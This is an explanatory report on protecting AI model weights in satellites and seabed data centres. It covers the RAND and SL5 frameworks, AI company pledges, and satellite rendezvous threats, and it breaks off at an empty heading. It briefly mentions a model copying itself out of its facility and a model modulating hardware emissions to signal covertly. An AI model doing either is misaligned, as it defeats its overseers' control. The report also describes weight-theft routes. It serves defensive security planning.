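# Securing AI model weights in facilities nobody can physically inspect or reach

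## Model weights and the facilities nobody can visit

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Grok, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers. Almost all of the money and computing that went into the model was used to produce the list, and anyone who copies it can run the model. Developers therefore guard their weights, usually in ordinary data centres with fences, cameras, locked racks and technicians who notice when something looks odd.

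Since late 2025, companies have been putting AI computers on satellites in low Earth orbit and in sealed capsules on the seabed, where there are no technicians, and they are planning many more. An *unreachable facility* is a site that holds AI computers and that no person can visit in normal operation. *Sealing* is the moment after which no person can touch the hardware, such as the launch of the satellite or the lowering of the capsule. The owner can protect the machines in the usual ways until sealing, but afterwards has only what the builders put inside and whatever can travel over a data link.

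### What a thief would take

Stealing weights means copying them, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The owner can't cancel stolen weights like a bank card or reset them like a password, because they work equally well on anyone's computers. Even if a court orders the thief to delete the weights, it cannot find copies the thief has already passed on. Much of the protection against misuse of a commercial model is on the developer's own servers, where filters screen requests and staff close accounts, so a thief avoids it. Further training can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Almost the only thing that helps the victim is that a stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it.

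The size of a weights file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the storage each one takes up. For example, one trillion parameters take up about 1 terabyte at one byte each, or about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A drive that holds this much fits in a pocket. Sending 1 terabyte over a network takes a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second, about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit per second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The file's size therefore gives some protection against theft over a slow connection, but very little over a fast one.

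*Inference* means running a finished model to answer requests. The processors read the model's weights for every piece of text they produce, so a facility that does inference must hold a complete, working copy. Companies intend to do inference in orbit, which would put finished weights there rather than the partly trained ones that training would involve. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, presents its orbital hardware as a system for "data center-class inference in space". Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by a research organisation, concludes that limited bandwidth between satellites will probably confine orbital data centres to inference, at least early on.

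### What is operating

The best-known orbital AI computer is Starcloud-1, a satellite that the American startup Starcloud launched in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100. The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI computing, and data centres on the ground use it in large numbers. According to *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026), it was the first chip of that class to reach orbit. The satellite was still circling the Earth about fifteen times a day at the end of February 2026, according to the tracking page *Orbital elements of STARCLOUD-1*, but the page doesn't show whether the chip was still working.

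Accounts differ on which models Starcloud-1 has run. Dina repeats the company's statement that it ran "a version of Google's Gemini". Goraka's *Starcloud Achieves First Orbital AI Model Training with Nvidia H100 GPU*, a secondhand summary of the company's December 2025 announcement, names Gemma instead, along with NanoGPT, a very small model that Starcloud trained in orbit on the works of Shakespeare. The difference matters for weight security because Google keeps Gemini's weights secret but lets anyone download Gemma's, so a thief who took Gemma from the satellite would have gained nothing. The satellite more likely ran Gemma. Google builds Gemma from the same technology as Gemini, which would explain the loose wording, and the usual H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the trillion-parameter file in the illustration needs.

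China has more satellites in orbit. Forethought reports that its Three-Body Computing Constellation had twelve in operation by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen3 models, so here too there was probably little to steal.

Axiom Space, an American company building a commercial space station, put a small Amazon computer on the International Space Station in 2022 and launched its first orbital data centres in 2026, according to Giella (2026), in *Nvidia launches major space computing plan as Huang testifies to Congress*. The 2022 computer is a borderline case because it was in orbit but astronauts lived next to it.

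Undersea data centres have a longer record. Microsoft's Project Natick sank a capsule of servers off Scotland and raised it in 2020. Clubic's *Data center sous-marin* (2026) reports that the servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land, but that Microsoft never put them back. In May 2026 the Shanghai Lingang undersea data centre started up with a capacity of 24 megawatts, as a joint project of HiCloud Technology and the state-owned China Communications Construction, according to China Money Network's *China’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacenter Revolutionizes Energy Efficiency* (2026). It sits ten metres below the surface, more than 10 kilometres from the coast, and draws its power from a nearby offshore wind farm. Clubic treats it as a commercial service, while Ammon News' *World’s first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026) calls it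 a "demonstration project". Under either description it is a working site, with about two hundred times the power capacity of the satellite that SpaceX hopes to fly next year.

### What is announced

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites, authorised the company to fly up to one million data centre satellites under the name Starmind. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reported that SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to launch them all. The company aims to launch the first in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*.

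The design has become fairly concrete over the year. In June SpaceX showed a satellite called AI1 that would supply an average of 120 kilowatts, enough, by Elon Musk's estimate, for the equivalent of one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Kenney, 2026, *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*). In August Nvidia (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of its newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. On 1 December the adapted version was named Kyber Galaxy and, according to Giella, described as about a third of the size of the rack on the ground, with the same computing density. It holds 72 GPUs, and *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that it is due to fly in 2027.

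Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, doubts that the fleet will reach a million satellites and expects a pilot fleet at most. He counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, while SpaceX says its long-term goal requires thousands a year. (He once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence.) He may well be right, but for the security of weights, the size of the fleet matters less than the size of the computer on each satellite. Even if each of a satellite's 72 GPUs had only the 80 gigabytes of memory of an H100, together they would hold 5.8 terabytes, enough for the trillion-parameter model several times over. A single satellite could therefore carry a model far too large for Starcloud-1.

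The other plans are smaller or less definite. Starcloud has booked 2027 flights for two 8-kilowatt Starcloud-2 satellites, which will run inference for customers including US government agencies, and it has asked the FCC for permission to operate 88,000 satellites, according to Dina. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly its TPU AI chips in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight. Chinese state media have spoken of an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

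As of December 2026, no operator appears to have announced that any of these facilities holds frontier weights, meaning those of the most capable current models. The models named so far are small or open, except for one doubtful mention of Gemini. This is weak evidence that the seabed holds no frontier weights, because a 24-megawatt site there has ample room for a frontier model and the reports on it do not name customers or models. It is somewhat better evidence for orbit, because so little large hardware has flown. That could change quickly. SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models, and Nvidia describes a common architecture and software ecosystem for the racks that will run Grok on the ground and the one that will fly. Neither company has promised to put Grok's weights on a satellite, though it would be strange never to use the hardware that way.

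### Three degrees of unreachability

"Nobody can visit" covers quite different situations. In the mildest, somebody could get to the machine, but the trip is slow or expensive enough that the operator plans to do without it. Axiom's 2022 computer on the space station was one example. The company could ask an astronaut to look at a cable, but it could not send its own technician at short notice. The Lingang site may be another example, since a diver could easily reach its depth of ten metres and inspect the outside of the hull, though not the servers inside.

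Natick is the clearest case of a unit that can be recovered, but only by taking the whole facility out of service. Nobody could open the capsule on the seabed, but Microsoft could raise it, and did. The owner of such a unit can still examine the hardware in a laboratory and check every seal, though perhaps years late. The examination can establish that a theft took place but cannot stop it. The prospect of an examination may still deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

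Some hardware never comes back. Starcloud has told the FCC that its satellites will end in "complete disposal via atmospheric reentry", so any marks an intruder left on them will burn up too. Since 2022, the FCC has required operators to bring satellites in low orbit down within five years of the end of their mission, as Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting* explains. Starmind may get an exception. SpaceX asked to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbits around the Sun, and the FCC put off its decision, according to Canales. A dead satellite left there would be permanently out of its owner's reach, but intact for any other spacecraft able to approach it.

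### Locks that need no guard

Cryptography provides most of the protection available for weights that have no guard. *Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret number, can read it. A key is commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so the owner of an encrypted terabyte has to hide only those 32 bytes.

Engineers distinguish three states in which data needs this protection. Encryption *at rest* covers weights stored on a drive. Encryption *in transit* covers weights sent over a link. This matters for satellites because one that works for five years will outlast several generations of models, and its operator will want to send up new ones. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX's traffic would pass by laser from satellite to satellite, through its Starlink network and down to ground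 stations. Protection *in use* is the hardest because a processor has to calculate with the actual numbers, so at some point the weights must exist unencrypted inside the machine.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) addresses that last state by isolating code and data in part of a processor from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. Using TEEs to protect data while a computer works on it is called *confidential computing*. Nvidia advertises a rack-wide TEE for the ground-based Vera Rubin NVL72 but does not mention one on its page for the orbital platform.

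Other tools establish what a machine is running. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. A hash of the software or settings loaded on a machine is called a *measurement*. The holder of a private key can use it to produce a *digital signature* for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the message came from that holder and hasn't been altered since it was signed.

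*Remote attestation* combines these. When the machine starts, a small piece of hardware measures the first program before letting it run, that program measures the next, and so on up to the software that will handle the weights. The machine then signs a report of the measurements and sends it to a *verifier*, a party elsewhere that compares them with the expected values. If they match, the owner can release the key that decrypts the weights, which otherwise stay encrypted. The first component in the chain is the *root of trust*, hardware that everyone has to assume works correctly because no earlier component can check it.

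### What a person on site does

Much of the security in an ordinary data centre depends on people inspecting it in person. A technician opens a rack and finds a device that isn't on the plan, or a guard checks why a door is open. If a server behaves strangely, an engineer can unplug it and take it to a laboratory. The central question about unreachable facilities is which protections normally require someone on site, and what, if anything, can do that person's job.

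The technician's independence is the hard part to replace. She sees the rack herself, whatever its software reports. A satellite's operator learns about its computer almost entirely from data the satellite sends down, and an intruder who controls the computer may control some of that data. Attestation makes the report hard to forge, but it relies on a root of trust that nobody can examine after sealing. Outside oversight also relies on the operator's reports. According to Newsweek, the Starmind licence requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation. The regulator cannot tell from these counts whether anyone has interfered with the computers.

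Ordinary hardware failures make sabotage harder to detect in orbit. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing each year to failures, and that dead chips stay where they are. No satellite with 72 GPUs has flown, but at that rate one would lose six or seven of them in its first year. On the ground, someone would remove each failed chip and could find out why it failed. In orbit, a chip that someone has disabled may look the same as one that has failed, and an operator who expects half a dozen failures a year has little reason to be suspicious of one more.

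Distance also helps the defender. Forethought suggests that orbital data centres may be more secure against data theft than those on Earth. That is surely right for some kinds of theft, since no intruder or employee can walk out with a drive. But distance does not protect against an attacker who altered the hardware before launch or who gets in over the data link, and there is no technician on site who might notice either attack.

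## What weight-security frameworks assume about attackers and buildings

How much the lack of an on-site technician matters depends on who wants the weights. An intelligence service might alter a satellite's computer before launch, but a hobbyist won't. In the published frameworks for weight security, the expected attacker determines which locks, guards and walls a site needs. These frameworks appear to be written for buildings on land.

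### RAND's attackers and levels

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as training an imitation on a model's answers), access to isolated networks or leaked signals, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job applicants.

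Physical access is the largest category, with seven attack vectors that range from leaving a small device near a machine to a military takeover of the site. Some are cheap to carry out. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, according to their resources and skills. Its experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class would be to succeed with each attack vector in a single operation against an average technology company. They judged eight vectors feasible only for the top two classes, which consist mainly of states. Each class has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5, and RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below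 it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical security at the site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Whatever a cloud provider's data centre already has |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, and a log of restricted visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, and regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
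| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, of a kind the top states can run more than 100 times a year | More guards and digital surveillance, a log of all access, and a ban on devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Still more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, and routine, rigorous inspection of devices |

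The benchmarks depend more on people at the site as the security levels rise. Even SL3, which is not aimed at state attackers, includes routine sweeps of the premises for hidden devices, and nobody can carry out those sweeps inside a sealed capsule.

Distance keeps out intruders on foot, but it helps with only a few of the 38 attack vectors. Seven of the 38 concern physical access, and one of those seven is access to devices in other places, presumably including an engineer's laptop. Distance also makes leaked signals harder to pick up. Most of the other vectors, including ordinary hacking, bribery and supply chain attacks, work about as well against a satellite as against a warehouse in Virginia. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. An orbital operator therefore can't compensate for a weak ground network by keeping the weights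 several hundred kilometres away.

The experts largely agreed about hacking. Their answers on physical access, supply chains, leaked signals and human intelligence varied widely, and they agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. They agreed least about cases such as a state tampering with hardware before it is sealed. On the top two levels, some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

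RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because models have to serve customers. The SL5 benchmark keeps weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, but it has an exception for production use, and RAND wrote that production models would need more research before they could meet the level. It recommended developing something like a *hardware security module*, a sealed device that uses secret keys internally and never releases them, with an interface designed for AI. A satellite that answers requests over a narrow link is somewhat similar. It is easier to monitor than a building full of staff, but that helps only if nobody tampered with the hardware before it was sealed.

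### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted in March 2026, turns RAND's top level, SL5, into specific requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. In May 2025 Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put the group at about 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical track had 100, including engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

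The document is version 0.1 and deliberately incomplete. It is an *overlay*, a set of additions to the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. Where a control needs a number that the draft doesn't supply, each company chooses its own.

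Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working on the operation for years. The attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The main target is a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be more valuable for the company's own research than as a product. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at that threat.

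The company keeps its most valuable models on an *air-gapped* network, one with no connection to outside networks. A *Weight Enclave* is a further isolated part of that network whose machines have direct access to the weights. Training and inference both happen there. The machines run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may experiment with code on them interactively. A hardware limit on outgoing traffic makes sending the weights out impractically slow. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

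These rules exclude most of what companies plan to do in orbit, whether or not satellites can be guarded. Since the network has no publicly accessible components, a satellite that answers customers' requests could not belong to it. A company could at most use satellites for its own research. A satellite with 72 GPUs might then count as one facility and could hold a large model alone. Spreading a model over several laser-linked satellites would probably break the single-facility rule.

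The draft applies to *covered models*, and each company decides which of its models are covered. A company can easily avoid applying the draft in orbit by keeping its covered models on the ground and flying only models whose loss it could tolerate. Operators have more or less done this so far, whether or not security was the reason.

### Requirements that assume people or a building

The physical requirements draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on secure rooms for its most sensitive information. The SL5 version of such a room is a *Red Zone*, which must contain every system with network access to the protected models. This requirement presumably covers the ground control room from which staff would run a satellite's computer. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys, and not about sabotage or other threats, could drop parts of ICD 705, but the draft does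 not list which ones.

The table below sorts the main requirements by what could serve the same purpose after the facility is sealed. The sorting is this report's interpretation, and the Task Force's draft mentions neither orbit nor the seabed. "Location" means that the distance or the surroundings already fulfill that purpose. "Machine" means that equipment built in before sealing might fulfill it. "No published substitute" means that nobody appears to have published a full substitute.

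| Requirement | Purpose | What could serve it after sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Entry vestibules with interlocking doors | Keep out people who follow an authorised person in | Location |
| Presence of two cleared people | Stop one insider from acting alone | Location for physical access, machine for remote commands |
| Unbroken, soundproof walls without windows | Stop outsiders from watching or listening | Location |
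| Response to alarms in 5 or 15 minutes | Interrupt an intruder | Machine |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Contain electromagnetic signals that leak information | Machine, with some help from location |
| Inspection of hardware before first use | Find tampering in the factory or in transit | Not needed: people can do this before sealing |
| Periodic inspection afterwards | Find later tampering, or what the first inspection missed | No published substitute |
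| Ban on wireless devices | Stop data from leaving by radio | Seabed: not needed, since a cable can carry the data. Orbit: no published substitute |
| Protected cabling for enclave traffic that leaves the site | Stop anyone from tapping the line | Seabed: perhaps a machine. Orbit: no published substitute |
| Encrypted physical media for large transfers | Keep whole models off network links | No published substitute |

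**Doors and insiders.** Every entrance to a Red Zone needs a vestibule with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. A satellite in service has no entrance, so it loses no security by omitting these. The draft also requires that "two authorized individuals must be present at all times", which would rule out any unstaffed site if an auditor took it literally. But two-person integrity usually means that nobody is ever alone with the equipment, and an empty room satisfies that. An insider could still misuse the system from a console on the ground. The draft separately requires two people to approve sensitive operations, and the company can enforce this by splitting a secret between them so that neither can act without the other.

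**Alarms.** Red Zones need motion detectors and sensors at every entry point. Someone has to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in an approved container. A running rack of servers seems closer to the first case. No guard can reach a satellite in 5 minutes, but the guard's purpose is to stop the intruder before he finishes, and a machine could do that by erasing the keys when a sensor trips. Thiergart and colleagues themselves list such erasure as a possible response to tampering with AI chips. However, the machine can't inspect the site to check whether the alarm was false.

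**Shielding.** Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing, and TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against this. Racks in a Weight Enclave need enclosures that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions on purpose to communicate in secret. Shielding is only metal, so it can travel with the computer, but it adds mass, which matters to an operator who pays for every kilogram sent to orbit. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. On the seabed, seawater helps by absorbing most radio signals over a short distance. Red Zones also need dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can learn about the computation from the power line.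 This risk applies to an undersea site fed by a wind farm, but not to a satellite with its own solar panels, which has no shared line to analyse.

**Inspection.** The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, by methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It also has companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The owner of an unreachable facility can do all of these tests before sealing it, and has every reason to be thorough, because none of them are possible afterwards. A signed software report can't replace an X-ray, since an added component may be undetectable by any software on the machine. The NIST control behind this requirement is meant for equipment that has left areas under the organisation's control. That description also fits a satellite on its way to the launch pad and then into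 orbit.

The draft sets no interval for the later inspections, so the owner of a capsule that is brought to the surface every few years, as Project Natick's was, could argue that infrequent inspections comply. The owner of a satellite that burns up at the end of its life could not make that argument.

**Links.** Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone has to run in a *protected distribution system*, a hardened conduit with alarms. US government practice for secure rooms requires this only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require it for encrypted traffic too, so an operator can't offer strong encryption as an equivalent. A cable to the seabed could have armour and perhaps sensors along its length, although protecting 10 kilometres of it would be much harder than protecting a duct between two buildings. A laser or radio beam can't run in a conduit at all. A satellite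 also couldn't comply with the ban on wireless devices, because it needs wireless equipment to communicate.

**Large transfers.** When a company wants to move more data out of an enclave than the traffic limit allows, it has to send encrypted drives. If the limit is low enough that stealing a model would take two years, the owner would also need two years to send a model of the same size from an enclave on the ground to a satellite. In practice, a satellite would launch with its weights already aboard and keep them until it fell from orbit. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that the limit may make training across distant sites infeasible, and they speculate that the sites could exchange updates on physical media once a day. That could work between two cities, but not with a satellite in low Earth orbit, because no courier delivers drives there.

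### Doubts about the rules

Some of the requirements that fit unreachable facilities worst are also unsettled in the draft. It lists as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state, even with several *encryptors* (devices that encrypt everything passing through a link) in series. The draft requires two of these, from different suppliers, at each connection between facilities. If such a connection can't be secured, distributed training would be slow and awkward for a data centre on land, and satellites would be ruled out because they have no other kind of connection. If it can, much of the case for the conduit rule and for sending large transfers on drives would disappear, and an SL5 satellite for internal research would be at least imaginable.

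Under ICD 705, a government body accredits each secure room. In the SL5 version, the company's own chief security officer or site manager does it, and Thiergart and colleagues also wonder whether this gives meaningful assurance by comparison. The problem is worse for an unreachable facility, though a government accreditor would only partly solve it. The accreditor could examine the hardware before sealing, without the company's motive to be lenient, but could not inspect it again afterward. From then on, both the accreditor and the company would depend on the machine's own reports.

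*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, covers only the computing environment of an AI data centre. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, and those are the parts that would have to change most for a site without a fence. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements for government suppliers. If this one does too, it could apply to data centres in orbit fairly soon, because Starcloud plans to sell inference to US agencies. Wiley Rein also notes that NIST treats links between data centres as a separate threat, since attackers can intercept traffic on the public networks that carry them.

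Older data centre standards don't help much with securing model weights specifically. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies several gaps, including the lack of a definition of model weights as critical data and of inspection points in the networks that connect AI chips.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic publishes dated security goals and archives old ones, so outsiders can follow how its promises change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plan is to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3. The May 2025 version of the policy defined the security part of ASL-3 as being "highly protected against non-state attackers", which puts it somewhere near RAND's SL3.

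The recommendation for the industry is stricter, with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research in key fields. Anthropic does not commit to this on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a policy research organisation, explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if others match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic does not promise SL5 in any of its plans.

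Anthropic has experimented with the kind of isolation that SL5 calls for. According to *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), the company was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was more optimistic. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had built prototype environments to test how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the accompanying physical controls. In the same update, it added data centre physical security to the improvements it wants to make by July 2027, because it is building more of its own data centres. The public roadmap, which omits some details for security reasons, does not mention orbit or the seabed.

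Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It might let an operator on the ground notice that someone had altered or swapped the model on a satellite. The check would not detect that someone had copied the weights, because the original would still give the same answers.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, found only formatting changes in the 6 July 2026 revision of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have had some contact with the SL5 work. The draft's acknowledgements name Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues state that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. The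 listing also does not commit any of the three companies to meeting the standard.

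## Who could reach the hardware, and how tampering would show

Several requirements of the SL5 Standard guard against intruders walking in, so they lose their purpose in orbit only if distance keeps people away from the hardware. If people can reach it, the owner needs a way to detect an intrusion in time to respond.

### The argument from distance

The argument predates orbital AI, as *SpaceTEE* (Michalevsky, 2017) proposed keeping valuable signing keys on a CubeSat, a satellite about ten centimetres across, on the grounds that a state could shoot it down but not capture it. Building and launching one would cost around $170,000, somewhat more than a comparable tamper-proof device on the ground. Tracking networks follow objects as small as a baseball, so anyone relying on the satellite could check a public catalogue daily and stop trusting the satellite if another object came near it.

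Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom (2026), in *Space Fabric*, make the same case for today's satellites. All three work for a company called SpaceComputer. On the ground, someone who has a machine to himself for long enough can attach probes to it and undermine even a trusted execution environment. In orbit, they argue, only a state with anti-satellite capabilities could do anything similar. Rendezvous and docking are extremely difficult and expensive, and an unauthorised approach would show up in the satellite's orbit, communications or telemetry (the data it sends down about its own condition). They conclude that orbit "eliminates the threat vector entirely", so designers can concentrate on software and cryptography.

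Several hundred kilometres of altitude is about as good as physical security gets against criminals and industrial spies, but it doesn't entirely rule out physical access. SL4 and SL5 concern attacks by states, so an argument that makes an exception for states can't show that weights are secure at either level. Rezabek and colleagues also concede that a sophisticated attacker might approach by stealth. Their threat model assumes that nobody touches the hardware after launch, so their security analysis isn't evidence that nobody will.

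### From inspection to capture

To steal model weights from a satellite, a thief must match its orbit, grab it even though it has no handle and may be turning, and get through to the electronics. The data on the drives is encrypted, so he also needs either the key or a machine still running with the weights unencrypted in memory. Then he has to get the data or the hardware back to Earth.

Spacecraft have already moved satellites in orbit and brought some back to Earth. In 1984 a Space Shuttle crew caught two stranded communications satellites that weren't designed for retrieval and brought them back. The Shuttle retired in 2011, and nobody has publicly returned a satellite of that size since. In 2020 a robotic servicing craft built by the American company Northrop Grumman docked with an ageing Intelsat satellite and moved it. (NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026),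 a University of Virginia study, wrongly lists this as something the United States can't yet do.) In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite to a disposal orbit, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. In March 2026 a Chinese company launched a servicing satellite with a flexible robotic arm, this time into low Earth orbit, where the AI satellites will be.

All of those targets had willing owners, and the work is hard even then. Smith (2026) reports in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* that NASA paid Katalyst Space $30 million to build and launch a robot that would catch the Swift telescope, which has no grappling fixtures, and raise its orbit. Swift's operators helped by turning the telescope to reduce drag. The robot launched in July 2026, lost the use of its reaction wheels after a thruster valve and two power switches failed,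 and never made the rendezvous. This failure offers a defender only limited comfort, because the robot went from contract to launch in a little over nine months, well within the life of a satellite. The $30 million is also only 3% of the budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume for their attacker, who could afford to fail several times.

No spacecraft is publicly known to have opened or plugged into another country's satellite, but states often fly close to other countries' satellites without permission. Two Russian satellites called Luch have spent years near European and American communications satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. The first parked near at least 22 of them between 2014 and 2021, typically some 70 kilometres away, according to Meduza's *From Cold War interceptors to Ukraine* (2026). RAND's commentary *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications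 from European Satellites* (2026) adds that the pair sometimes came within five kilometres. American inspection satellites have come within about ten kilometres of other satellites, and an Australian company, HEO, has flown past a classified Chinese satellite to examine it. Chinese spacecraft have practised close approaches since 2008, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024).

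This year's clearest case involves a commercial satellite in low orbit. In late May, four Russian military satellites moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite belonging to a Finnish company whose images Ukraine uses, according to *Checkmate?*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI. On 30 September one of the four, Cosmos 2612, began manoeuvring to match the satellite's altitude and orbital period. Marco Langbroek, an independent observer in the Netherlands, tracked the manoeuvres, according to David (2026) in *Russia’s “Cat-and-Mouse” Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite*. Estimates of the distance between the two satellites vary. For 17 October, *Западные наблюдатели заметили опасное сближение российского спутника с финским* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 4.8 kilometres from the tracking company LeoLabs and 1 to 2 kilometres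 from Langbroek. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* puts the closest approach under one kilometre.

A visiting satellite one kilometre away probably can't read weights out of a processor. Michalevsky cites experiments that recovered secrets from a computer's stray signals at up to tens of metres, and a signal that spreads freely is 10,000 times weaker at one kilometre than at ten metres. This is some reassurance, but a state will have better antennas than a university, so it doesn't rule out the attack. Eavesdropping on the satellite's links is much easier. The Space Review explains that Luch, at its usual distance, sits inside the beam that a ground station sends up to the neighbouring satellite. Anyone sending weights to a satellite should assume that somebody may be recording the transmission, and rely on the encryption.

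### Would the owner notice?

Rezabek and colleagues are mostly right that an approach would be noticed. RUSI considers manoeuvres in space hard to conceal, and past cases support this. An individual observer was able to follow Cosmos 2612. Commercial satellites took pictures from orbit of a group of Chinese satellites that spent nearly ten months manoeuvring around one another, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's SJ-6 Satellites* draws on those pictures.

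Contact between satellites is harder to detect than an approach. In June 2025 a Chinese refuelling satellite, SJ-25, closed in on SJ-21. AIAA's *Sat Tracking Firms Say Chinese Satellite Appears to be Trying First-ever On-orbit* (2025) reports that telescopes on the ground couldn't confirm that the two had docked, and that the tracking company Slingshot Aerospace called its data "inconclusive". The Space Force told Breaking Defense that the satellites were "moving in sync" but did not say whether they had docked. A satellite's owner relying on ground tracking might know that another craft had come alongside but not whether it had touched anything. The satellite's own telemetry would help, provided the other craft had not taken control of it.

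Michalevsky's remedy, to stop trusting any satellite that has had a visitor, suits signing keys because users can reject every signature made after the visit. It doesn't protect weights, because a thief can still use the copy. The owner has to erase the weights, or the key that decrypts them, before the visitor makes contact. ICEYE had about four months between the change of orbital plane and the first close manoeuvres, and then another two and a half weeks until 17 October, so an owner who was watching could have erased them in time. Deciding to do so would be hard, because a rival could then shut a satellite down just by flying near it.

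In orbit, another spacecraft would take the place of the guard who answers an alarm. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. Armed forces will presumably assign them to their own most valuable satellites first. The satellite ICEYE-X36 weighs under 100 kilograms, and RUSI thinks it probably carries no defences and too little fuel to keep evading a pursuer.

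### The seabed is easier to reach

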